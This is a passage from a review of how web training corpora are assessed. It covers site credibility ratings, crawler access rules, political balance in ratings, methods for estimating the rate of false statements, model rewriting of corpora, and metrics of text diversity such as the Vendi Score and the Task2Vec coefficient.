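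Each CRED-1 score is a weighted sum. Half the weight goes to the site's category on the source lists, such as "fake" (0), "conspiracy" (0.1) or "mixed" (0.5). The rest goes to the Iffy rating, the number of published fact checks about the site, its popularity and its age. If one of these is missing, its weight is added to the category's. Google's database had fact checks for only 67 of the 2,672 domains, so most of the scores contain little evidence beyond the original lists. Half the domains are in the "mixed" category, meaning they publish some accurate reporting, which a curator would lose by blocking the whole list. Loth and colleagues also warn that a site missing from the list is not necessarily reliable.

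Another weakness of links is that they change quickly. Only 19% of the links in CrediBench appeared in all three months. Kondrup and colleagues trained a links-only model on October's data. It classified 73% of domains correctly in October but 47.5% in November. The accuracy of a model that also used text barely changed, falling from 81.4% to 81.2%.

### Rating a site by reading its articles

New sites have few links and no reputation. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) therefore used software to judge sites by their articles alone. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, with equal numbers of high, medium and low credibility according to Media Bias/Fact Check. A language model, Llama 3.3, compared each article with search results and classified it as factual, mixed or misleading. It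 also checked for propaganda, political bias and deceptive titles. Its factuality judgements correlated at 0.89 with the majority view of three human annotators.

The system gives newer articles more weight. An article's weight is 1 / (*y*ᵣ − *y* + 1), where *y* is its year of publication and *y*ᵣ is the year of the site's latest article, so articles from the latest year count fully, those from the year before count half, and those from two years before count a third. A decision tree then turns the weighted shares of factual, mixed and misleading articles into a rating for the site. This rating matched Media Bias/Fact Check's factual rating for 95% of sites, compared with 90% without the weights. The difference is only five errors (four instead of nine), so the improvement could easily be smaller on another set of sites.

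These figures are much better than CrediBench's, though the tasks differ and 300 sites is a small test. The system also requires much more processing. It read an average of 84 articles per site, and at that rate it would need to read about 2.8 billion articles to cover the August 2026 crawl. It seems better suited to checking the few thousand sites that contribute the most text. The weights may also be wrong for a training corpus, which can include pages from many years of crawls. A site that has recently improved would get a rating that is too high for its older pages.

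Both systems learn to imitate human raters, so they can at best reproduce those raters' judgements, including any mistakes the raters share. Asking language models to rate sites by name isn't an independent check either. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit by Yang and Menczer in which nine models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with experts' ratings. Knowledge-Based Trust, an older Google method, instead scores sites by checking facts extracted from their pages.

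### What crawlers can reach and what corpora contain

A researcher could use an open list like CRED-1 to count the pages and tokens that known low-rated sites contribute to C4, FineWeb or Dolma. This would give a useful minimum estimate of the unreliable content in each corpus, but there seems to be no recent published count for any of the three. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) mentions a 2023 analysis that found content tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories in C4. That finding doesn't show how common such material is.

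Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied which sites try to keep AI crawlers out. Site owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier research found that major AI crawlers generally respect the file if their operators have promised that they will. The researchers used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to select 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, then checked their robots.txt files for rules against 63 AI crawlers and other automated agents.

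Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Fewer misinformation sites have the file, and across all working sites the figures are 58% and 7%. The gap has grown quickly since September 2023, when 23% of reputable sites and 4.6% of misinformation sites barred an AI crawler.

For open corpora, the most important crawler is Common Crawl's own, CCBot. By May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites with a robots.txt file barred CCBot, compared with 3.1% of misinformation sites. If CCBot obeyed all these rules, misinformation sites would make up 27% of the study's working sites that it could crawl, up from 17%. This is only an illustration, because the study left out most mid-quality sites and the calculation counts sites rather than text.

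The change would also affect only new crawls. C4 and other corpora built from old crawls still contain pages from sites that have since barred CCBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured what site owners permit, but did not examine any training corpus. Some owners also refuse crawlers' requests directly, regardless of their robots.txt rules. When the researchers' software identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block it. The difference in access may therefore be smaller than the difference in robots.txt rules.

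### Do reliability ratings favour one political side?

In the United States, where most of the research comes from, right-leaning sources get lower reliability ratings on average. Media Bias/Fact Check gives its lowest credibility rating to 1,231 right-leaning sources and 527 left-leaning ones, a ratio of 2.3. It has rated only about 1.3 times as many sources on the right as on the left, counting those with a score of at least 2 out of 10 in either direction. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025) compared seven social media platforms and found a correlation of −0.93 between how far right the news shared on a platform leaned and how highly raters scored its sources.

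One explanation is that the raters are biased against the right. Another is that right-leaning sources, or at least those that people submit for rating, make more false claims. Media Bias/Fact Check gives the second explanation for its own figures, saying that users submit more right-leaning sites, that it has documented over 1,000 sites from politically connected right-leaning networks that imitate local newspapers, and that many low-rated sites on the right spread misinformation about climate change, vaccines and elections. These are the rater's own reasons, so we can't use them to settle whether it is biased.

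The criteria could also produce a gap in scores without bias or false reporting. A researcher quoted in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* says that small, highly partisan sources tend to lack editorial practices and transparency, which lowers their NewsGuard scores. If one side has more such sites, its average score will be lower even if its articles are equally accurate.

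Researchers can test for rater bias by replacing the raters with a politically balanced group. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* that did this. The study covered 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. The researchers measured the quality of the news each group linked to, using ratings of 60 sites by eight professional fact-checkers and, separately, by politically balanced groups of ordinary people. With either set of ratings, the pro-Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets, which included people from 16 countries.

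Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of site ratings. In this system on X, a post counts as misleading only if users with diverse views agree that it is. Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts flagged as Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users.

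I think these results make it unlikely that partisan fact-checkers account for the whole gap. But balanced raters can't correct for the choice of 60 sites, and both studies measure what people share, not what sites publish. A few popular false stories could account for many shares and very little text. Mosleh's co-author David Rand also notes that the users they studied don't represent Americans in general and that the data cover a particular period. We therefore can't infer from these studies whether the right-leaning pages in a training corpus are less accurate, or by how much.

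Automated ratings need to be tested separately from human ones. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite research by Yang and Menczer in which language models tended to give left-leaning sites higher credibility ratings. A curator who replaced human raters with a model might therefore add a bias that tests of the human raters would not reveal.

### What a reliability filter does to political balance

A reliability filter can change the political balance of a corpus whichever explanation is right. Suppose a corpus has 600 left-leaning and 400 right-leaning pages, and the filter keeps 80% of the left-leaning pages and 60% of the right-leaning ones. That leaves 480 left-leaning and 240 right-leaning pages, so the ratio of left to right rises from 1.5 to 2.0. In general, the new ratio is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the two keep rates, here 1.5 × 0.8 / 0.6.

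These numbers don't show whether the filter is biased. Perhaps 20% of the left-leaning pages and 40% of the right-leaning ones contain serious errors, and the filter removes exactly those. The corpus is then free of serious errors but less balanced. Or perhaps only 20% of the pages on each side contain serious errors, which would be 80 right-leaning pages, so at least half of the 160 that the filter drops shouldn't be removed. To find out which is the case, the curator could have a sample of the removed pages checked, ideally by a politically balanced group who can't see which site each page came from.

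The curator can also restore the original ratio after filtering, either by dropping a quarter of the remaining left-leaning pages or by including a third of the right-leaning ones twice. Both methods keep the gain in accuracy. Restoring the ratio makes sense if the curator wants the corpus to reflect the views on the web as a whole rather than the views on its reliable sites.

### Where one score per site fails

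Every method that gives a whole site one score assumes that the site's pages are about equally good, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true. Low-rated sites often republish stories from better sources, such as the Associated Press. A site-level filter treats these copies as unreliable even though they are identical to the originals.

Curators who use site ratings should filter by them before deduplicating, or at least make deduplication keep the copy from the highest-rated site. Otherwise, deduplication may keep only a low-rated site's copy of a story, and the reliability filter will then remove the story from the corpus, even if a higher-rated site also published it.

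Copying can also carry unreliable text to well-rated sites. State-scripted news, for example, spreads well beyond official government sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that reader comments can also end up in curated training corpora. A newspaper's rating covers its journalists' work, so it may not apply to all the text extracted from its pages.

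## Can the truth of the statements in a corpus be measured?

Site ratings can't show how much of a corpus is false, because reliable sites publish some false statements and unreliable sites publish many true ones. Measuring that requires checking the statements themselves. No one appears to have published a rate of false statements for any web-scale corpus, although researchers have built most of the tools for estimating one.

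### Inferring facts and sources together

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google system that rates web pages by the accuracy of their factual claims. It can start without a list of known facts because it judges sources and claims by each other. A source is accurate if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if accurate sources make it.

Sixteen programs, called extractors, turn sentences into triples such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). They make many mistakes. For example, an extractor might infer from "A, the president of B" that A is a citizen of B, which is false when B is a company. The system therefore has to distinguish false statements on a page from extraction errors.

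The paper's worked example has eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Together, the extractors report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so a simple count is tied.

The system first works out what each page states. Each extractor has a recall *R*, the probability that it reports a statement that is on the page, and a false extraction rate *Q*, the probability that it reports one that isn't. If an extractor reports a statement, it adds ln(*R*/*Q*) to that statement's score, and if it doesn't, it adds ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)). The best extractor has an *R* of 0.99 and a *Q* of 0.01, so it adds or subtracts 4.6. A poor one, with 0.33 and 0.22, adds only 0.4 or subtracts 0.15. On one of the "Kenya" pages, only this poor extractor reports "USA". Its total score is −9.4, which corresponds to a probability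 of almost zero, so the system treats the report as a misreading.

The next step is to estimate which nationality is correct. Suppose that each page is right 60% of the time and that there are ten equally likely wrong answers. A page is then 15 times as likely to state the true answer as any particular false one (0.6 / 0.04). "USA" appears on four pages, so its weight is 15⁴, or 50,625. "Kenya" has a weight of 15², or 225, and each of the nine answers that appear on no page has a weight of 1. "USA" therefore has a probability of 99.5% and "Kenya" 0.4%.

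Finally, the system sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states. Judged on this fact alone, the "USA" pages would score 0.995 and the "Kenya" pages 0.004. The system also updates its estimates of the extractors' error rates, then repeats the cycle with the new numbers, so that accurate sources count for more.

Dong and colleagues applied this method to 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages. They could score only 119 million pages, or about 6%, because the system needed at least five correctly extracted triples from a page. To test the scores, they examined ten triples from each of 100 random websites that had scored above 0.9. A site passed if at least nine of its triples were true, correctly extracted, relevant to the site's topic and not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, as when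 a site about Hindi films stated that the films were in Hindi, and no site failed because of false facts.

The system also ranked all 15 gossip sites from a published list in the bottom half, although 14 of them were in the top 15% for PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. But the researchers did not check a random sample of low-scoring sites, so we don't know how often the system gives an accurate site a low score.

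Of the 1.3 billion triples in the paper that the researchers could label true or false, only 11.5% were true. Most of the other 88.5% were extractors' mistakes, not false statements on the web. The triples cover only a fixed list of attributes, such as birthplaces and nationalities, and leave out most of what people argue about.

### Checking claims one at a time

Language models have removed the need for a fixed list. In the usual method today, a model splits a document into short claims that make sense on their own. A search engine then finds relevant passages for each claim, and a model decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it or do neither.

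*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this method to the English Wikipedia. Its software, CLAIRE, looks for statements elsewhere in Wikipedia that contradict a given claim. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a French dukedom in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title's creation to 1492. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those flagged, or 3.3% of the 700, contradicted another statement (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%).

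The share of false statements in Wikipedia could be lower than this, because at least one of two contradictory statements is false, but it may not be the one in the sample. The share could also be higher, because the method misses any error that no other article contradicts. Many of the contradictions are small. In the team's larger collection of 331, 55% concerned numbers, and 23% were a difference of a single unit, such as one year.

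Extraction errors are still a problem, as they were for Google's extractors. To build that collection, the team's software selected 1,880 claims that other passages seemed to contradict. Annotators then checked each claim against its source paragraph and kept only 955. Errors are probably more common in this group than among extracted claims in general, because a garbled claim is likely to contradict another passage.

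Checking every claim in a web corpus would be very expensive. Semnani and colleagues' software found 89,300 claims in 10,000 passages of at most 320 characters, or about nine per passage. At four characters per token, that is at least one claim for every nine tokens. Even if web text had only a tenth as many claims per token, the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would contain about 170 billion claims. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per claim, checking them all would cost $170 million. Human fact-checkers could not check that many, since the world's more than 400 fact-checking organisations complete only about 110,000 checks a year, according to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025).

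Cost is a good reason not to filter a whole corpus claim by claim, but a researcher who only wants to know the rate of false claims can check a sample. With 10,000 claims, each from a different random document, the margin of sampling error on a rate of 5% would be about 0.4 percentage points. Even at a dollar per claim, this would cost only $10,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) sampled only 150 sentences to test the factuality of a 455-million-token corpus written by a language model. A sample of that size would give a margin of about 3.5 points on the same rate.

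Researchers have filtered the much smaller datasets used in post-training this way. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), one version of the data contained only claims that a set of reference documents supported. The paper counts that version as 100% factual by definition, because it used the same documents to filter the claims and to test them. Such a figure confirms that the filter was applied, but doesn't measure how many of the remaining claims are true.

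### Accuracy scores for whole documents

Some developers have scored pretraining data for accuracy at scale, but their models scored whole documents rather than individual claims and did not look up evidence. The largest example is Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which labels 23.6 billion web documents in 12 categories, including "technical correctness". A large model labelled a sample of the documents, and a small model trained to imitate it labelled the rest, using about 90,000 hours of graphics processor time.

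Technical correctness is one of the labels on which the models agree least. On randomly chosen documents, the large model's agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured by a variant of Cohen's kappa, was 0.52 for technical correctness and averaged 0.74 across all 12 categories. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models gave the same labels, since they could all label the same false statement as correct.

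*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) gave a "factual accuracy" score to each of 322 million educational web documents, which took about 2,300 processor hours. GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of excerpts and chose the more accurate one. A smaller model then learned to give each text a score *s*, such that the probability of GPT-4.1-mini choosing text *j* over text *i* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*sⱼ* − *sᵢ*)). For example, a text that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being chosen over it.

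Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't affect the result. The scores can rank documents, but they don't measure what share of statements is false. Garrod and colleagues kept documents that scored above the median for accuracy and for two other qualities, but even in a perfectly accurate corpus, half of the documents would score below the median for accuracy.

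The names of these scores can mislead too. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a classifier that selects "factual" web pages, by which the developers mean pages full of useful facts, so a page that confidently lists false dates might score well. Running the best version of this classifier over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 processor hours, so the developers used faster filters first and applied it to only about 5% of the text. This cut the processor time by more than a factor of ten and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. The same approach could reduce the computation needed for claim checking, if a fast filter could pick out the documents most likely to contain errors.

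### Correcting for the checker's errors

Suppose 5% of the claims in a corpus are false, and a checker flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. It correctly flags 4% of all claims (0.05 × 0.8) and wrongly flags 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1), for a total of 13.5%. A researcher who reported that total as the rate of false claims would overstate it by a factor of 2.7.

The correction is simple if the checker's error rates are known. Let *p* be the true share of false claims, *s* the share of false claims that the checker catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The total share flagged is then *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and solving for *p* gives

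*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%.

Errors in *f* matter most because they apply to every true claim, and most claims are true. If the checker really flags 8% of true claims, the correct answer is 7.6%, and if it flags 12%, the answer is 2.2%. Measuring *f* to within two percentage points takes roughly 1,000 claims known to be true, and even the standard test sets contain doubtful labels. Semnani and colleagues examined FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking software against Wikipedia, and found that other Wikipedia passages contradict 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported. A checker that flagged exactly those claims would seem to have a false alarm rate of 7.3%, although the contradictions it found were real.

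Error rates also vary with the text. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* reports that language models are especially weak at checking factual statements and claims in less-represented languages, so error rates measured on English news would be a poor basis for correcting a result from Hindi forum posts. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that would need relatively little compute to run on a large corpus, was right only 62.7% of the time.

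A better solution is to have people check every flagged claim, as Semnani and colleagues did. This removes the false alarms, so *p* is the confirmed share divided by *s*. If CLAIRE caught 80% of contradictions, the true rate in Wikipedia would be 3.3% / 0.8, or 4.1%. Its catch rate is unknown, so the team calls 3.3% a lower bound. To estimate the catch rate, people would also have to check a random sample of the claims CLAIRE did not flag.

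An imperfect checker works better for filtering than for measuring. If a curator removed every flagged claim in the first example, the share of false claims would fall from 5% to 1.2%, though 70% of the removed claims would be true.

### Statements that resist checking

These calculations assume that every claim is either true or false, but much of the text on the web doesn't fit that assumption. A search can't settle whether an opinion is true, and software can misread reports of opinions. Semnani and colleagues warn that a checker may treat "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" as a contradiction, although both can be true. Predictions can't be checked until the predicted date. A researcher could leave out opinions and predictions, but would then have to report how much of the corpus remained, since a 5% error rate means much less if it covers only a third of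 the text.

Fiction contains many false sentences that don't mislead readers. Garrod and colleagues scored the accuracy of a separate set of teaching materials. The scores for preschool texts fell into two clusters, and the researchers suggest that fairy tales may explain the lower one. A curator who filtered by this score might mistake children's stories for misinformation and remove them.

Some true statements become false with time. An example in Yandex's training data gives the hockey player Alexander Ovechkin's age as 40 and his date of birth as September 17, 1985. The age stopped being correct on September 17, 2026, but the date of birth is still right. A corpus built from many years of crawls contains many statements that have gone out of date, so its error rate depends on whether the researcher judges each page by the facts when it was written or by the facts today. The first standard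 is fairer for a historical archive, but the second matters more for a model that will answer questions about current law. Yandex's developers removed laws that were no longer in force.

Truth is hardest to measure on topics where agreement among sources has to serve as a proxy for it. Dong and colleagues' formula treats sources as independent, and they note that detecting copying among billions of sources remained an open problem. If four more pages copied the claim that Obama was Kenyan, there would be six pages for "Kenya" and four for "USA". With every page trusted equally, the formula would make "Kenya" 225 times as likely as "USA" (15⁶ / 15⁴). A modern checker that searches the web can make the same mistake, because the passages it finds may repeat the error it is supposed to catch. Even independent experts can agree and later change their minds. Semnani and colleagues list shifts in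 scholarly consensus among the things that software mistakes for contradictions.

### Having a model rewrite the corpus

A developer who could detect false statements might want to correct them instead of deleting them. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced such a plan for Grok, the model made by his company xAI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, a new version of Grok would rewrite that corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the result. Musk's stated reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*).

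Whether a rewrite like this makes a corpus more accurate depends on how often the model makes true statements false. Suppose again that 5% of statements are false and that the model corrects 80% of them. If it also makes 1% of true statements false, the share of false statements falls to about 2%. If it makes 5% of true statements false, the share rises to 5.75%. The break-even point is 4.2% (0.05 × 0.8 / 0.95). It is lower when the original text contains fewer false statements, and falls to 0.8% if only 1% of statements are false.

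A model that corrects a corpus could also shift its balance by examining some topics more closely than others. Musk asked users of X to submit "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true. The balance could shift even if every submission were accurate.

Rewriting can also add claims that weren't in the original. In one of Yandex's examples, a two-sentence passage says that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 and that it was Russia's capital until 1918. One rewritten version adds four other dated events from the period. Those dates are correct, but each is a new claim that someone would have to check.

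Other developers have rewritten web text for different reasons, and have mostly tested the trained model instead of the text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) acknowledges the risk that a rewriting model will invent things, and uses the trained model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as indirect evidence about factuality. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) rewrote text to make it safer and to add written-out reasoning, but not to correct facts. To assess factuality, they had a large model judge passages that a smaller model wrote during training. They told the large model to assume that the human-written original was accurate, so it might score a passage lower for correcting an error in the original.

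Rewriting a whole corpus with one model would also make its statements harder to check later. Agreement between two pages is evidence only if their authors could have made different mistakes. After one model has rewritten both pages, they may agree because the model made the same change to both. A developer who rewrites a corpus should keep the original text, since it may be the only independent evidence of what the model got wrong.

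## How is diversity turned into a number?

To measure diversity, a researcher has to decide which documents count as the same kind, but doesn't need to know which documents are right. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 188 papers that measure diversity, which use about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Few of the papers give a reason for their choice of measure.

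Three properties help to sort these measures: variety (also called richness, the number of kinds), evenness, and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another). In the survey, 78 papers counted kinds and 52 averaged the differences between items, but only three measured evenness on its own.

### Counting kinds

A count of kinds measures only variety, whereas Shannon entropy also takes account of evenness. If *pᵢ* is the share of documents of kind *i*, the entropy is

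*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

For a 70–30 split between two sides, *H* is 0.61. That number is hard to interpret by itself, so ecologists convert it to exp(*H*), the effective number of kinds. This is the number of equally common, wholly distinct kinds that would have the same entropy. A 70–30 split has 1.84 effective sides, a 50–50 split has 2, and a 95–5 split has 1.22.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) prefer the effective number to raw entropy because its ratios are meaningful. If a corpus goes from 8 equally common views to 16, its effective number doubles, but its entropy rises by only a third, from 2.08 to 2.77.

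The effective number still depends on how much weight rare kinds get. Suppose one view fills 90% of a corpus and ten others fill 1% each. A plain count gives 11 views and exp(*H*) gives 1.74. Another common formula, 1/Σ*pᵢ*², gives 1.23 because it puts more weight on common kinds. All three are Hill numbers, and some ecologists plot the whole family instead of choosing one. A curator worried that minority views are missing altogether would look at the count, while the other two numbers better describe what a model is mostly trained on.

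Sample size matters too, because a larger sample turns up more rare kinds. Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating coverage, the share of the whole population that belongs to kinds already in the sample. If a sample of *n* items has *f*₁ kinds that appear once and *f*₂ that appear twice, its estimated coverage is

1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂).

A sample of 1,000 claims with 100 kinds that appear once and 50 that appear twice has a coverage of 90%. To compare two sources fairly, a researcher shrinks the sample with the higher coverage until both samples have the same coverage.

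### Weighing how different the kinds are

The effective number treats all kinds as equally different. For example, one corpus about a speed limit might be split evenly between lowering it to 20 and lowering it to 25, and another between lowering it to 20 and abolishing it. Both have an effective number of two, although the second covers a much wider disagreement.

Rao's quadratic entropy takes the size of the disagreement into account. It is the average difference between two documents drawn at random:

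*Q* = Σ *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ*,

where the sum runs over all pairs of kinds and *dᵢⱼ* is the difference between kinds *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. If the difference is 0.2 in the first corpus and 1 in the second, *Q* is 0.1 and 0.5.

When every document counts as its own kind, Rao's formula gives the average difference between documents, one of the most widely used measures of diversity for text. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that this average hardly changes as an already diverse collection becomes more diverse. With *m* equally common, completely different kinds, it equals 1 − 1/*m*, so going from 50 kinds to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

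Measures of this type can also give a higher score to a more polarised corpus. If three positions lie on a line at 0, ½ and 1, with a third of the documents at each, the average difference is 0.44. Deleting every document in the middle raises it to 0.5, although only two positions remain. Someone who selected political text to maximise average difference might therefore remove compromise positions.

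### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's own measure, the Vendi Score, combines the effective number with degrees of similarity. The user chooses a function that gives any two documents a similarity, usually from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical documents. Comparing all *n* documents with one another produces an *n* × *n* table, the matrix *K*. The next step is to divide *K* by *n* and find its eigenvalues, *λ*₁ to *λₙ*, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in the table. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

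Vendi Score = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*).

If the documents fall into completely distinct kinds, the eigenvalues are the shares of each kind, so a 70–30 split again gives 1.84.

The diversity score of a set of articles depends on how similarity is defined. If two articles about taxes and two about immigration all support the same party, the set scores higher when "similar" means sharing a topic than when it means supporting the same party.

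| Two articles are similar if they share | Eigenvalues of *K*/4 | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| A topic | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| A side | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Either (half a point for each) | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.75 |

A corpus can be diverse in topic but uniform in viewpoint. Adding articles that support the same party on a hundred more topics would raise the topic score to 102 but leave the viewpoint score at 1.

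The third row is closest to what researchers usually do. They use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and then compare the lists. An embedding can reflect topic, style and opinion together, and nobody chooses how much each one counts. A curator who didn't know that every article took the same side would therefore consider 1.75 a reasonable diversity score.

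The Vendi Score does have one clear advantage over average difference, because it detects when two features go together. Suppose that both tax articles support the party and both immigration articles oppose it. If two articles get half a point of similarity for sharing a topic and half for sharing a side, the score is 2. If each topic instead has one article for the party and one against, the score rises to 2.83. The average difference is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal that the first corpus has only one side on each topic.

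In real data, the choice of similarity measure can change which set of images scores as the most diverse. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, computed Vendi Scores for nine sets of handwritten digit images. When they compared the images pixel by pixel, thin digits were the most diverse set, with a score of 38, and thick digits the least, with 14. When they compared the directions of the edges in each image, thick digits were the most diverse.

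Computing the score directly is impractical for a large corpus, because a million documents would need a table with a trillion entries. With embeddings of *d* numbers each, a *d* × *d* table gives the same eigenvalues. But the score can't exceed *d*, so a researcher who uses embeddings of 384 numbers can never find more than 384 effective kinds of document, however many the corpus contains.

### Testing the measures

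Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures. They built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only variety, only evenness or only disparity increased from one dataset to the next. They then checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. Some datasets were simulated points, and others were sentences from English Wikipedia, classified into kinds by article topic.

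Six measures ordered the simulated data almost perfectly, but none did so well on real sentences. Average pairwise difference did particularly badly, and its correlation with the right order was about half what it had been on simulated data. The best measure was graph entropy, which treats the texts as a network and computes an entropy from the distances between them. Its average correlation with the right order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score.

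No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so you can't tell from a higher score which of them changed. The results also depended on the embedding model. Average pairwise difference detected evenness poorly with one model and well with another, and an embedding designed to capture writing style couldn't detect diversity of topic. The test covered only topics in single sentences, so it is unknown how well any of the 21 measures would detect diversity of opinion in long web pages.

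Nguyen and Ploeger argue that researchers should use measurement theory to test whether diversity measures are valid and repeatable. They also want measures to be easy to interpret, practical to compute on large datasets and useful for deciding what to change. Embedding-based measures do poorly on the last point because they show how similar the texts are but not what is missing. A table of categories is better for this because a curator who sees that one view has a 2% share knows what to look for.

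They also recommend naming exactly what a study measures, citing a paper that used the label "instruction diversity" for a measure of meaning alone. They want more attention to the people who produced the text, including their dialects and backgrounds. They warn against maximising a diversity score blindly, since irrelevant text can raise it.

The mathematicians Mironov and Prokhorenkova, cited by Sourget and colleagues, list three requirements for a diversity score: monotonicity, uniqueness and continuity. Roughly, the score should rise when items move further apart or when a new item replaces a duplicate, and small changes to the items should change it only slightly. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found two measures that meet all three requirements, but both take too much computation to use in practice.

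### The Task2Vec diversity coefficient

An older measure compares batches of text by their effect on a model. *Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The method draws a batch of 512 short passages from a corpus, retrains only the model's last layer on it, and calculates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix). The list of sensitivities is the batch's Task2Vec embedding. Two batches have similar embeddings if the model's predictions on them depend on the same parameters. The diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between embeddings, usually over all 19,900 pairs of 200 batches.

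| Text | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---|
| Almost always the same token | 0.053 |
| US patents | 0.158 |
| PubMed abstracts (biomedical research) | 0.168 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.214 |
| C4 | 0.237 |
| The Pile | 0.246 |
| Pile-CC (the web pages in The Pile) | 0.250 |
| Random tokens | 0.404 |

The order is mostly as expected, with narrow collections at the bottom and web text above them. But gibberish scores highest by far, and Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that high diversity could simply be noise. The Pile also scores slightly lower than its web pages alone, although it adds 21 other collections to them.

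The likely reason is that the coefficient measures differences between batches. If every batch is a random mixture of all the sources, the batches resemble one another. A combination of five collections scored 0.217 when each batch mixed them and 0.294 when each batch came from only one. Scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers drew their batches the same way.

Miranda and colleagues also trained models of 51 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on patents, PubMed abstracts or an equal mixture of the two. The mixture had a diversity coefficient of 0.195. They measured the models' loss, or prediction error, on other corpora. The table gives some of the losses on C4 (lower is better).

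| Parameters | Training tokens | Patents | Abstracts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 550 million | 5.82 | 5.85 | 5.63 |
| 117 million | 2.2 billion | 5.29 | 5.30 | 5.15 |
| 204 million | 1.31 billion | 5.40 | 5.25 | 5.05 |
| 7 billion (one of seven runs) | 25 million | 6.69 | 6.45 | 6.36 |

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the effective number of tokens over which the model's prediction is spread. For the model with 117 million parameters, this number was 198 with patents alone and 172 with the mixture.

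The mixture had the lowest loss on C4 in every row of the table, but this is weak evidence that the coefficient predicts performance. There were only three training sets, and the two smallest models did slightly worse when trained on abstracts than on patents, even though abstracts have a higher coefficient. On another test corpus, OpenWebText2, training on abstracts alone gave a lower reported loss than training on the mixture in three of the seven runs with 7 billion parameters. The models in those seven runs had at least 275 times as many parameters as training tokens, so they were barely trained.

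The mixture may have done better because it was closer to the test data. Google's patent site is the largest source of tokens in C4, which also contains a lot of scientific text, so a model trained on both would have an advantage however diverse its training data was. A better experiment would include equally diverse mixtures that have little in common with the test corpus.

### Do diversity scores predict performance?

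Recent experiments only partly support the claim in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) that diversity is a key determinant of how well models generalise.

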